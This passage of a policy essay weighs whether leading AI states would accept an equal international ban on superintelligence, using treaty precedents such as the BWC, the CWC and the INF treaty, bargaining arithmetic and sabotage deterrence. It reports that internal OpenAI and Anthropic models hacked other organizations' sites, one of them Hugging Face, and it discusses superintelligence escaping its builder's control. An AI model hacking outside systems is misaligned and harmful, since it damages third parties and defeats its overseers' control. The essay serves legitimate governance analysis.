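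The NPT's tiers also lasted because bombs remained difficult to make. Enriching uranium still takes large, specialized facilities, half a century after the treaty took effect. Training a model of a given capability, however, gets cheaper every year, so the leading AI states might need more and more intrusive controls to keep others out. Coe and Vaynman's logic implies that the leading states would be unable to sustain coercion if too many others could build dangerous systems at low cost.

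The most important difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is that a warhead does not pursue goals of its own. The five could treat their weapons as a source of security because they expected them to work when ordered and to do nothing otherwise. A superintelligence might not obey the state that built it, and if the risk of shared ruin were large enough, even a leading AI state would prefer an equal ban to tiered restrictions. The nuclear powers responded to the risk of accidents and unauthorized launches with locks, safer designs and stricter command, without giving up their weapons. If engineers could not make a superintelligence equally obedient, an exemption like the one the five have defended since 1968 would give an AI power the right to build something it could not use safely.

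## Equal bans that the same powers accepted

All five nuclear powers have joined two equal bans, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. These treaties help show when a leading state will give up a weapon.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American program to build biological weapons. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its stock in front of reporters. No treaty required this, and Nixon had no assurance that the Soviet Union would do the same.

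The Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, written for a review meeting that October, lays out the reasoning inside the government. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. Retaliation in kind would come too late, because the United States would first have to detect the attack and then wait for its own agents to cause disease. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political harm from keeping a full capability was unacceptable. Every agency opposed keeping one, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

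Britain had drafted a treaty against biological weapons, and the United States could support it only by limiting itself to defensive research. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, received notes for the same meeting. According to these notes, the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, with a research base and a production plant in readiness, the United States "could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use." Officials thus judged the renunciation partly on whether they could reverse it. A leading AI state that stopped training but kept its chips and researchers would have a similar fallback.

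Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records his decision to keep them for deterrence and retaliation. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and American officials generally believed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger. Nerve agents work fast enough for the battlefield, and answering a chemical attack in kind would force the attacker to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing too. Washington faced the same rival and had the same reasons for distrust in both cases, but it gave up only the weapon its officials thought useless and kept the one they thought might be useful.

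The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear powers can veto an investigation. American officials could tolerate this because they didn't think a cheater would gain much.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. In the same years it was building a much larger weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build it to between 1969 and 1971. A supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat ran much of the work. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, one of Biopreparat's former leaders, places this work at more than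 forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The program used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier and hardier than natural strains.

Zilinskas offers several explanations for why Moscow wanted biological weapons after Washington had given them up. Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, knew that promising weapons would attract money that promising medicines would not. Military planners could also imagine using contagious diseases to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war, and noncontagious ones to offset China's larger population. These explanations are partly guesswork, since the official documents remain secret and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed had no access to the highest-level decisions.

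Distrust also contributed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB briefers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program was continuing. The United States may have encouraged this belief. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

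The treaty also made a secret arsenal more valuable, because countries that believed everyone had given up germ weapons had less reason to prepare defenses against new ones. Zilinskas thinks surprise was one of the program's main attractions.

The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in 1984, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the weapons program in 1992, though Russia has denied it again since Vladimir Putin took power. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department believes that China had an offensive program until at least the late 1980s, and that nobody has verified that it was dismantled. China joined the convention in 1984, so if the State Department is right, two of the five kept weapons programs while they were members.

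The United States nevertheless stayed in the treaty. Leaving would only have freed it to build weapons it had already decided it didn't want.

### Chemical weapons

By the late 1980s the United States was willing to give up chemical weapons as well, but at first it asked for a privilege. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98% of the American stock within eight years of a treaty, but wanted to keep the last 2% until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would divide states into two classes, as the NPT does, and Bush dropped the demand in May 1991.

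This may be the closest precedent for an equal ban on superintelligence. A leading state asked for a tier, failed to get it and accepted an equal ban. In the symbols used earlier, T > B > N. But the tier was small and temporary, and Bush gave up much less than a president would by renouncing a lead in AI.

Chemical weapons had also become less valuable. Zilinskas quotes Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general, as saying that they lost their significance once nuclear weapons arrived, but that the Soviet Union "could not concede to the U.S. superiority in this field." Moscow therefore kept thousands of tons of a weapon it considered secondary. If each side holds a weapon mainly because the other does, both can give it up together and lose very little. Concern about relative gains can help a ban when neither side has a lead worth keeping.

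The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction. The same duties apply to the largest possessors, whereas the NPT lets the five nuclear powers choose which facilities to open to inspection.

By July 2023 OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of the world's entire declared chemical weapons stockpile, 72,304 metric tons. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Together they held about 97% of the total, so the two strongest military powers did almost all the disarming. The United States finished last, 11 years after an already extended deadline (OPCW 2024).

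Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared, but it is harder to confirm that it declared everything. The OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of keeping hidden stocks. The convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so in its first 25 years. American law also lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, a small exemption that the United States wrote for itself. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called for inspections of suspect Russian sites, and for members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refused access.

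### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The limit was zero for both, but to reach it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The Soviet Union accepted a ban at zero, despite having more than twice as many missiles, because its numerical lead overstated its advantage. Soviet intermediate-range missiles could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland, while American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. By giving up missiles that threatened America's allies, the Soviet Union removed a threat to its own territory.

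The Soviet Union had rejected the same limit when President Reagan proposed it in 1981. The United States had not yet put any of these missiles in Europe, so the Soviet Union would have given up its weapons in return for a promise not to deploy them. NATO began to deploy American missiles in late 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev, who also wanted to reduce military spending, accepted the limit in 1987.

Both countries also had substitutes for the banned missiles. The Soviet Union could aim long-range missiles at the same European targets, and the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. If the Soviet Union had relied on its intermediate-range missiles to deter an attack on itself, a lead of 1,000 would have been much harder to give up.

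Verification was good by the standards of arms control. The two countries used on-site inspections for these missiles before they risked using them for long-range ones. Baker finds no known major failure in the INF system and reports that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation.

Detecting a violation didn't keep the INF Treaty in force, however. Russia secretly built and deployed a banned missile, the SSC-8, and in 2019 the United States announced its withdrawal, according to The Washington Times (2020). Russia denied the violation, and the treaty ended that August. The United States also had reason to leave because China, which the treaty didn't bind, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. A US-China ban on advanced AI could lose its appeal in the same way if a third country caught up.

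How the United States responded to cheating depended on whether it wanted the banned weapon. It stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention after a huge Soviet violation because it still had no use for biological weapons. It left the INF Treaty after a smaller Russian violation because by 2019 it had a use for intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

### Weapons that nobody had yet

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its members to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 forbids them to use environmental changes, such as earthquakes, as weapons if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Neither treaty required anyone to destroy an arsenal. No country had nuclear weapons in orbit or could cause an earthquake on demand, although the United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to flood enemy supply routes.

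The superpowers had nothing to dismantle under these bans and little reason to want the weapons, so it is hard to tell exactly why the bans were easy to accept. A missile on the ground could reach the same target as a bomb in orbit, usually at lower cost and with better accuracy, and weather could not be controlled reliably. The two treaties therefore don't show that a state will renounce something valuable just because it doesn't have it yet.

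Such a ban can also come under pressure later. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

### Comparing the treaties

The table rates each treaty on four conditions that might make an equal ban acceptable. The ratings are rough judgments. A "lead" means a clear advantage in the banned weapon when states made the treaty.

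| Treaty | Military value | Substitutes | Ability to verify | Existing lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low to Washington, higher to Moscow | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Very poor | Unclear |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Fairly low by then | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Good for declared stocks | Russia had somewhat more |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Moderate | Other missiles | Good | Soviet Union |
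| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Low | Missiles on land and at sea | Limited | None |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Low | Conventional weapons | Poor | Little or none |
| NPT, 1968 (tiered) | Very high | None of equal power | Good for declared sites | Five nuclear powers, above all two |
| Superintelligence (proposed) | Possibly decisive, possibly ruinous | Weaker AI, for some uses | Fair for large data centers, poor for research | None in the system itself, but the US leads in chips and models |

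Military value and substitutes distinguish the NPT from the equal bans better than the other two conditions do. Poor verification didn't stop the superpowers from signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and a large Soviet lead didn't stop the INF Treaty. The leading states could do without the weapons forbidden by each of the five equal bans, but they had no substitute for nuclear weapons.

Verification seems to affect whether a state complies with a ban more than whether it signs. The Soviet Union could sign the Biological Weapons Convention and break it at little risk, and Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the program secret among its attractions. A government's signature on an unverified ban is therefore weak evidence that it has accepted equal restrictions.

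The column for substitutes also shows a problem with treating these bans as alternatives to the NPT. Nuclear weapons were the main substitute for chemical and biological ones. In 1969 some American officials argued that the United States could give up chemical weapons because nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack. The staff summary also describes biological weapons as relatively cheap and within reach of virtually any industrial country. An equal ban on them therefore benefits the five more, because it takes a cheap weapon of mass destruction from weaker states and leaves the five with an expensive one that others are not allowed to have.

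If the five accepted these bans because they kept their nuclear weapons, the bans support the argument for tiers as much as they count against it. A leading state may accept equality in one weapon because it keeps its privilege in another. The American lead in chips could make an equal ban on superintelligence acceptable to the United States, as nuclear weapons did for the ban on biological weapons in 1972, unless the new ban took away the chips too.

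### Which precedent fits superintelligence?

The best reason to expect a leading state to accept an equal ban is still that nobody has a superintelligence to give up. In this respect, superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons in orbit more than the arsenals that the five nuclear powers defended in 1968.

Nixon's staff thought a state that used biological weapons could not be sure of controlling their effects, and the same may be true of superintelligence. If Washington and Beijing both believed Scher's warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builder too, the military value in the last row would be negative, and they would lose little by accepting an equal ban.

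But a superintelligence would be far more valuable than orbital bombs were, if its builder could control it. A 10% chance of gaining something worth 100 units is worth as much as certain possession of something worth 10. A government may therefore value the prospect of superintelligence more than many weapons it already has, unless it also sees a large risk of ruin.

AI is also unusually valuable commercially. Scher compares it with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company exaggerates the difference, but it is still large.

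The older bans also allowed most peaceful uses. A country without germ weapons or nerve gas can still make vaccines and pesticides. But a ban on superintelligence would forbid the system that might produce the greatest civilian benefits, although weaker AI could provide some of them. The more useful weaker AI proved to be, the less people would give up under a ban.

Verification supports both views. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processors in nearly all AI chips, which would help inspectors track new chips. But Scher considers monitoring research one of the plan's weak points.

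The most worrying precedent is the Soviet program of the 1970s. When the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, nobody had antibiotic-resistant plague made for war, just as nobody has superintelligence now. Soviet scientists, including Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded their government that a new technology would make such weapons powerful and that the Americans were probably working on them too. The government signed the ban and started building the weapons. Ovchinnikov's case rested on what biological weapons might do in 1985, whereas the American staff had judged them by what they could do in 1969.

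Superintelligence also has a large imagined payoff, fast-moving technology and research that is easy to hide. But large training runs are harder to hide than a fermenter in a vaccine plant, so an AI treaty could have much better inspection than the biological convention. Without such inspection, a ban might be as easy to break as to sign, because nobody has the weapon yet.

### A small and selected sample

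The table's seven cases can't establish which condition matters most. Even if each of the four conditions had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and the table covers only a few of them. The finding that states refuse equality when a weapon is very valuable rests on nuclear weapons alone. The cases also aren't independent, since the United States and the Soviet Union shaped nearly all of these treaties, and both had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

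Hindsight also affects the ratings, because a weapon is easy to call unimportant after a state has given it up. The American documents of 1969 are more useful than most evidence because officials wrote down their low opinion of biological weapons before Nixon decided to renounce them. No comparable Soviet record is available, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program.

The table also leaves out most failures. Governments rarely open serious negotiations on a ban that they expect a leading state to reject, so existing treaties are disproportionately ones that leading states could accept. A wider sample might lead to a different conclusion. For example, Britain and France joined the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. These mines matter far less than nuclear weapons, and armies have other ways to defend a border, but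 this was evidently not enough to persuade the three largest military powers to accept a ban.

The table omits public disgust, which may have mattered a great deal. The Geneva Protocol had prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war since 1925, and Nixon's staff worried that keeping biological weapons would be politically damaging. Scher notes that people don't yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see these weapons. An American president who renounced superintelligence today would give up something that many voters and investors associate with medicine and economic growth.

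## Ways a leading state might come to accept an equal ban

A leading state might come to accept an equal ban in at least seven ways. For example, voters, investors or a president could change their minds about superintelligence. In the symbols used earlier, some of these changes raise B (the value of the ban), some lower N (the value of no agreement) or T (the value of tiers), and a few reduce k (the leader's sensitivity to the gap with its rival).

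### A stronger belief in the danger

A government that saw more danger in superintelligence would see less value in the race and in any tiers that let it continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any country that understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it, because its leaders don't want to die.

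Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless state might gamble on a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, since nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. But a president would probably consult other experts too, and the typical estimate in the survey of AI researchers described earlier was about 5%, roughly the risk in that gamble.

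The summer of 2026 provided a small test of whether AI incidents would lead governments to restrict development. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organizations' sites (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Both companies paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. On September 8, Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." The incidents gave the U.S. and Chinese governments more to discuss, but neither stopped its companies.

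A worse accident might do more, but two leaders could still draw different conclusions from it. Suppose one thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody can control a superintelligence, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. An accident that is 90% likely if control is impossible, and 60% likely otherwise, would raise their estimates to about 14% and 60%. Both would be more worried, but their estimates would be further apart, and the first leader might still want to race.

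Leading states might also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party trusts its control over Chinese laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If each government thinks the danger comes from the other's laboratories, an accident will make it want to restrict its rival, not itself.

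The effect of an accident would also depend on its kind. If terrorists used a stolen model to attack a power grid, the obvious response would be to keep such models away from terrorists, which is closer to tiers than to an equal ban. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy already describes misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between China and the United States. An accident at a careful laboratory in a leading state would be much better evidence that the leading states themselves should stop.

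Sharing evidence could help the two governments reach the same conclusion. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack and answer questions. The United States would lose little of its lead through such a briefing, but Beijing would get some idea of what unreleased American models can do.

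Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom jointly warning a leader who remains unconvinced that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. That might well restrain North Korea, but it would be less effective if the United States refused to sign the ban, because the coalition would lack its strongest member.

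### Doubt about who will win

A leading state also has less reason to race if it might lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some bargains are possible only behind a "veil of ignorance", before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could agree in advance that whichever won would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign because each could prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

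This is true of states that dislike risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people do when it comes to wealth, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis set an index of this aversion at 1.4. Suppose a state with the same index has a chance p of winning everything and would keep a share L if it lost. The smallest guaranteed share it would accept, s, is then given by

s^(−0.4) = p + (1 − p) × L^(−0.4)

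MacAskill and Moorhouse don't make this calculation, and the figures below are only illustrative.

| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share if the loser keeps 1% | Smallest acceptable share if the loser keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 24% |
| 80% | 16% | 52% |
| 95% | 56% | 83% |

If the loser would keep a tenth, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would want a 52% share, so an even split would almost satisfy it. A leader with a 95% chance would want 83%. If the loser would keep almost nothing, even the likely winner would accept a much smaller share. But governments may be more willing to gamble for power than people are for income, and a government that wanted to outrank its rival would want a larger share.

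MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind an agreement to share the wealth from superintelligence, not a ban. They think there could be so much wealth that a small share would be worth more than a state could expect from trying to win. A government that found this convincing might prefer joint development to a ban. But they point out that the winner would have no reason to keep its promise to share once it had superintelligence. An equal ban avoids this problem because no state would have superintelligence.

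The United States has some idea of its chances of winning a race to superintelligence. It knows that it has far more chips than China, and its companies know how good their unreleased models are. As it became more confident of winning, it would demand more from any agreement. Doubt about who would win is therefore most likely to help persuade it to accept an equal ban while superintelligence still seems some way off, or if Chinese models catch up with American ones.

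### The threat of sabotage

A leading state might also give up racing because its rivals wouldn't let it finish. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Spies would first find out what a rival was training. Hackers or insiders could then quietly corrupt the data or the model so the model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it.

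A credible threat of this kind lowers N. In the worked example, a leader with k = 1 values no treaty at 9, the ban at 8 and tiers at 11. Suppose successful sabotage would leave both states with 3 units. The leader would then prefer the ban to no treaty if the chance of this were above about 17%. If its rival would sabotage a program under tiers just as readily, the leader would prefer the ban to tiers once that chance rose above about 38%.

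Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the threat would be reliable. Both states would need to know which activities would provoke an attack, and each would need to detect those activities and act before its rival finished. Large training runs might give enough warning, but a small amount of extra training on an existing model might give none. Each state's security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting in the rival's spies. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side improved its defenses.

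Governments may not be willing to carry out the threat, either. Barnett and Scher note that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Bombing a data center in the United States, which can retaliate with nuclear weapons, would be riskier for China than attacking China's program would have been for the United States.

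If the threat of sabotage did work, it might make a ban seem unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could stabilize the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations. The United States could then keep its chips, better models and freedom from inspection while everyone stayed short of superintelligence. It might prefer that outcome to an equal ban. The threat therefore makes a ban more attractive only if it is frightening but too dangerous to rely on.

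Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. A state that wanted to protect its ordinary data centers would have a reason to let others check them. The inspectors could be AI systems that examined code on-site and reported only whether it complied, which would reveal less than human inspectors might. Barnett and Scher add that states could dismantle some data centers to lengthen the warning time. A standoff with that much monitoring would resemble the international system for halting AI that Barnett and Scher favor.

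They also warn that deterrence between rivals doesn't make AI itself safe. Even if the United States and China credibly gave up trying to dominate each other, their companies could still rush toward superintelligence to make money.

### Letting the leader keep what it has

A leading state might also accept an equal ban more readily if it had to give up little else. Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, and keep running old models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility but could still use them remotely. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, so American chip companies would keep many of their customers.

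These terms raise B for the United States. In the earlier bargaining example, a payment of 2 units was enough for even an extremely sensitive leader. A lasting advantage in chips might be worth that much to the United States, and China would not have to pay anything.

Companies are harder to compensate. Much of their value depends on models they haven't built yet, so permission to keep selling the current ones wouldn't make up for a low training limit. The US government could pay them. Scher and colleagues point out that the Fifth Amendment allows the government to seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation, though taxpayers would bear the cost.

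The chips that make the ban acceptable to the United States also make it less safe for China. Suppose a forbidden training run would occupy all of China's AI chips for 70 days. The United States, with seven times the computing power, could finish it in 10 days, leaving little time to stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that if states decommissioned their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they leave the chips in place, partly to make the agreement politically possible. China might refuse to sign unless the United States gives up some of its chips, which would remove the compensation.

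### Limits that come in stages

Several small steps may be easier to accept than one large one. Small steps can also lower k, because each government learns more about what the other is doing. An appendix to the agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out six stages as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; research on verification |
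| 2 | Annual confidential reports on the most important AI systems and data centers; advance notice of large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiations on limits; tests of ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect |
| 5 | Research on how to build superintelligence safely and manage its effects |
| 6 | Safe development of superintelligence |

The incident channel and the military pledge of 2026 cover parts of the first two stages, but the United States and China haven't agreed to give advance notice of training runs. The main difficulty is that a leading state would make almost all of its sacrifices in stage 4. It could complete the first three stages, learn a lot about its rival and then refuse to go further. It could also delay forever, since none of the stages has a date.

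In September 2026, the Center for American Progress made a more modest proposal, that the United States and China explore "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed of AI development. One of the five outcomes it suggested for their talks that month was a joint declaration in favor of publishing research on control and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The think tank argues that such research gives no country a long-term competitive advantage, and that the United States might benefit from publishing its research even if China didn't publish its own, because Chinese laboratories could use the American work to make their models safer.

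| Proposal | Result by early December |
|---|---|
| A hotline for urgent AI safety concerns | The governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" | None announced |
| A regular working group on pacing | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no announced plan to discuss pacing |
| A joint declaration on publishing safety research | None announced |
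| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | Separate accounts of the summit; China's says AI must stay under human control |

The definition may be the most important of the five. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had called for the two countries to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition. If the two countries could agree on a short list of dangers, they could limit those dangers without first settling who should lead in AI. China would then have less reason to see safety rules as another form of chip control, and the United States less reason to see them as a way for China to catch up.

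Some AI companies say they would welcome limits that also bound their competitors. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. New commitments by the heads of the two companies, among others, prompted the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). If the companies that would lose most from a limit help design it, a president will find it easier to accept. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted a formal pause of its own.

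The dialogue and incident channel that the governments agreed to in September fall far short of a limit. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and don't change the balance of AI power. Such measures can still prevent an accidental war.

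Even the dialogue might not last. An earlier US-China channel on AI, set up in Geneva, didn't survive the change of American administration. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the channel being run by generalist officials, without help from institutions that had technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. It concludes that support from leaders produces "a channel, not a process" unless the bureaucracy also supports the effort.

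Stages could also lead somewhere other than a ban. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues that the United States and China aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers it far more important, for now, that each country gets better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. It recommends that they share information on emerging threats and on ways to detect dangerous capabilities. This would probably reduce the risk of an accident. But if the two governments came to believe that they could build superintelligence safely, they would see less need for a ban.

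Scher and colleagues expect that chips secure enough to be monitored remotely would take two to five more years to develop, and inspectors would need regular physical access until then. They also consider bringing chips under inspection gradually. States might declare every data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give cheaters more time to hide chips.

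### Pressure from other states

Smaller states could lower N by making the race harder. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply chips or chipmaking equipment that the superpowers need, and they could delay an AI program by withholding them. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes that middle powers form a coalition to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Co-author eva b says the plan doesn't assume that the superpowers will cooperate at first.

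Amadori and colleagues argue that most of these countries have no good alternative. They can't compete in the race or stop it alone, so each may make what the proposal calls a "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with one superpower and hoping that the winner will respect its sovereignty. It would also have almost no control over whether the winner's system was safe.

Withholding supplies would work slowly. The superpowers would keep the chips they already had and could probably replace their foreign suppliers within several years. The coalition could also break up. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls a plan of this type an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Washington could offer the Netherlands guaranteed access to the best American models in return for continued exports, and it could remind South Korea that it depends on American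 protection from the North.

So far, middle powers seem more inclined to hedge. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which examines South Korea, Singapore and India, finds that they delay commitments and align selectively with competing powers. Some of the advice middle powers get also favors hedging. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies that would let a country develop and use AI in its own interest. Forethought's newsletter on the middle powers recommends that they secure access to frontier AI and build up factories, robots and other assets that would give them leverage later. A country with such access has more to lose by joining a coalition against its provider.

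The United Nations offers a less confrontational route. On November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He did not call for a ban on superintelligence, and Trump had rejected global AI rules only days earlier. Votes alone are also unlikely to persuade a leading state to accept a ban, since the nuclear powers refused the nuclear weapons ban that 122 countries had adopted.

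Other states may influence the leaders more by promising restraint than by threatening them. If the countries closest behind the United States and China had already signed the treaty and had inspectors in their data centers, the two leaders would worry less about one of those countries catching up while they held back. That would raise B for both leaders.

### Tiers with a date for equality

The United States might also agree to an equal ban in the future if it could have tiers first. Suppose that, in each year, tiers are worth 8 to the leader, the ban 5 and no treaty 6, so that it would refuse an immediate ban. A 30-year treaty that began with t years of tiers would be worth an average of

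5 + t/10

a year. This is more than 6 if the tiers last longer than 10 years. A leader that cared less about the distant future would settle for a shorter period, because the better years come first.

A treaty that gave the leader temporary rights would have to ban superintelligence for everyone from the first day, or the leader might build it before the deadline. Until the deadline, the leader could train weaker systems that still exceeded the limit for other states.

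Article VI of the NPT was also supposed to replace tiered restrictions with equal ones, but it sets no deadline for disarmament. An AI treaty would need a deadline, and the leader's extra rights would have to end on that date without another vote. For example, every permit to train above the common limit might expire on January 1, 2035. If the members had to vote to end the permits, the leader could block the vote.

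The treaty would also have to define equality in a way that inspectors could measure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the battleships each country had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991 set numerical limits on warheads and launchers. An AI treaty could count the sites licensed for large training runs, which would have to fall to zero, and the large chip clusters outside inspected facilities. Models would be harder to count. Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that a country had deleted an AI system, and a hidden copy would fit on a few storage drives.

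A date and a number aren't enough without a penalty for missing them, and Article VI has no penalty. On the day the permits expired, the leader would compare the 8 units it got from tiers with the 5 it would get from equality. It would obey only if the penalty for refusing exceeded 3 units a year.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has penalties, including sanctions and the surrender of AI hardware. But its Executive Council has to impose them by consensus, so the United States or China could block a penalty against itself. The agreement also lets individual members use cyberattacks or military force against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, but few countries would attack the United States over a lesser violation, such as an expired training permit.

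An automatic penalty would be harder to block. Scher and colleagues mention several measures that could discourage a country from leaving their proposed agreement, though the draft doesn't include them. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centers, or move important facilities to third countries that could seize them. Any of these measures could also enforce a deadline. If the leader kept training above the common limit after the deadline, the other members would withhold approval and its chips would stop working.

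A simpler penalty would release the other members from their own restrictions. Washington would worry that China could then train models as large as America's, but the same threat from Uruguay would not worry it. If the members carried out the penalty, they would also restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

A government that let others switch off its chips would already have accepted much of what makes an equal ban hard to sign. It might still prefer to start with tiers, to give its companies time to recover their investments and engineers time to improve inspection. But it might also sign hoping to escape the ban later, by stockpiling chips without locks or finding a way to remove the locks. Keeping the tiers for longer would make the treaty more attractive to the leader, but it would give China less reason to believe that switching off chips would still work as a penalty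 when the tiers were due to end.
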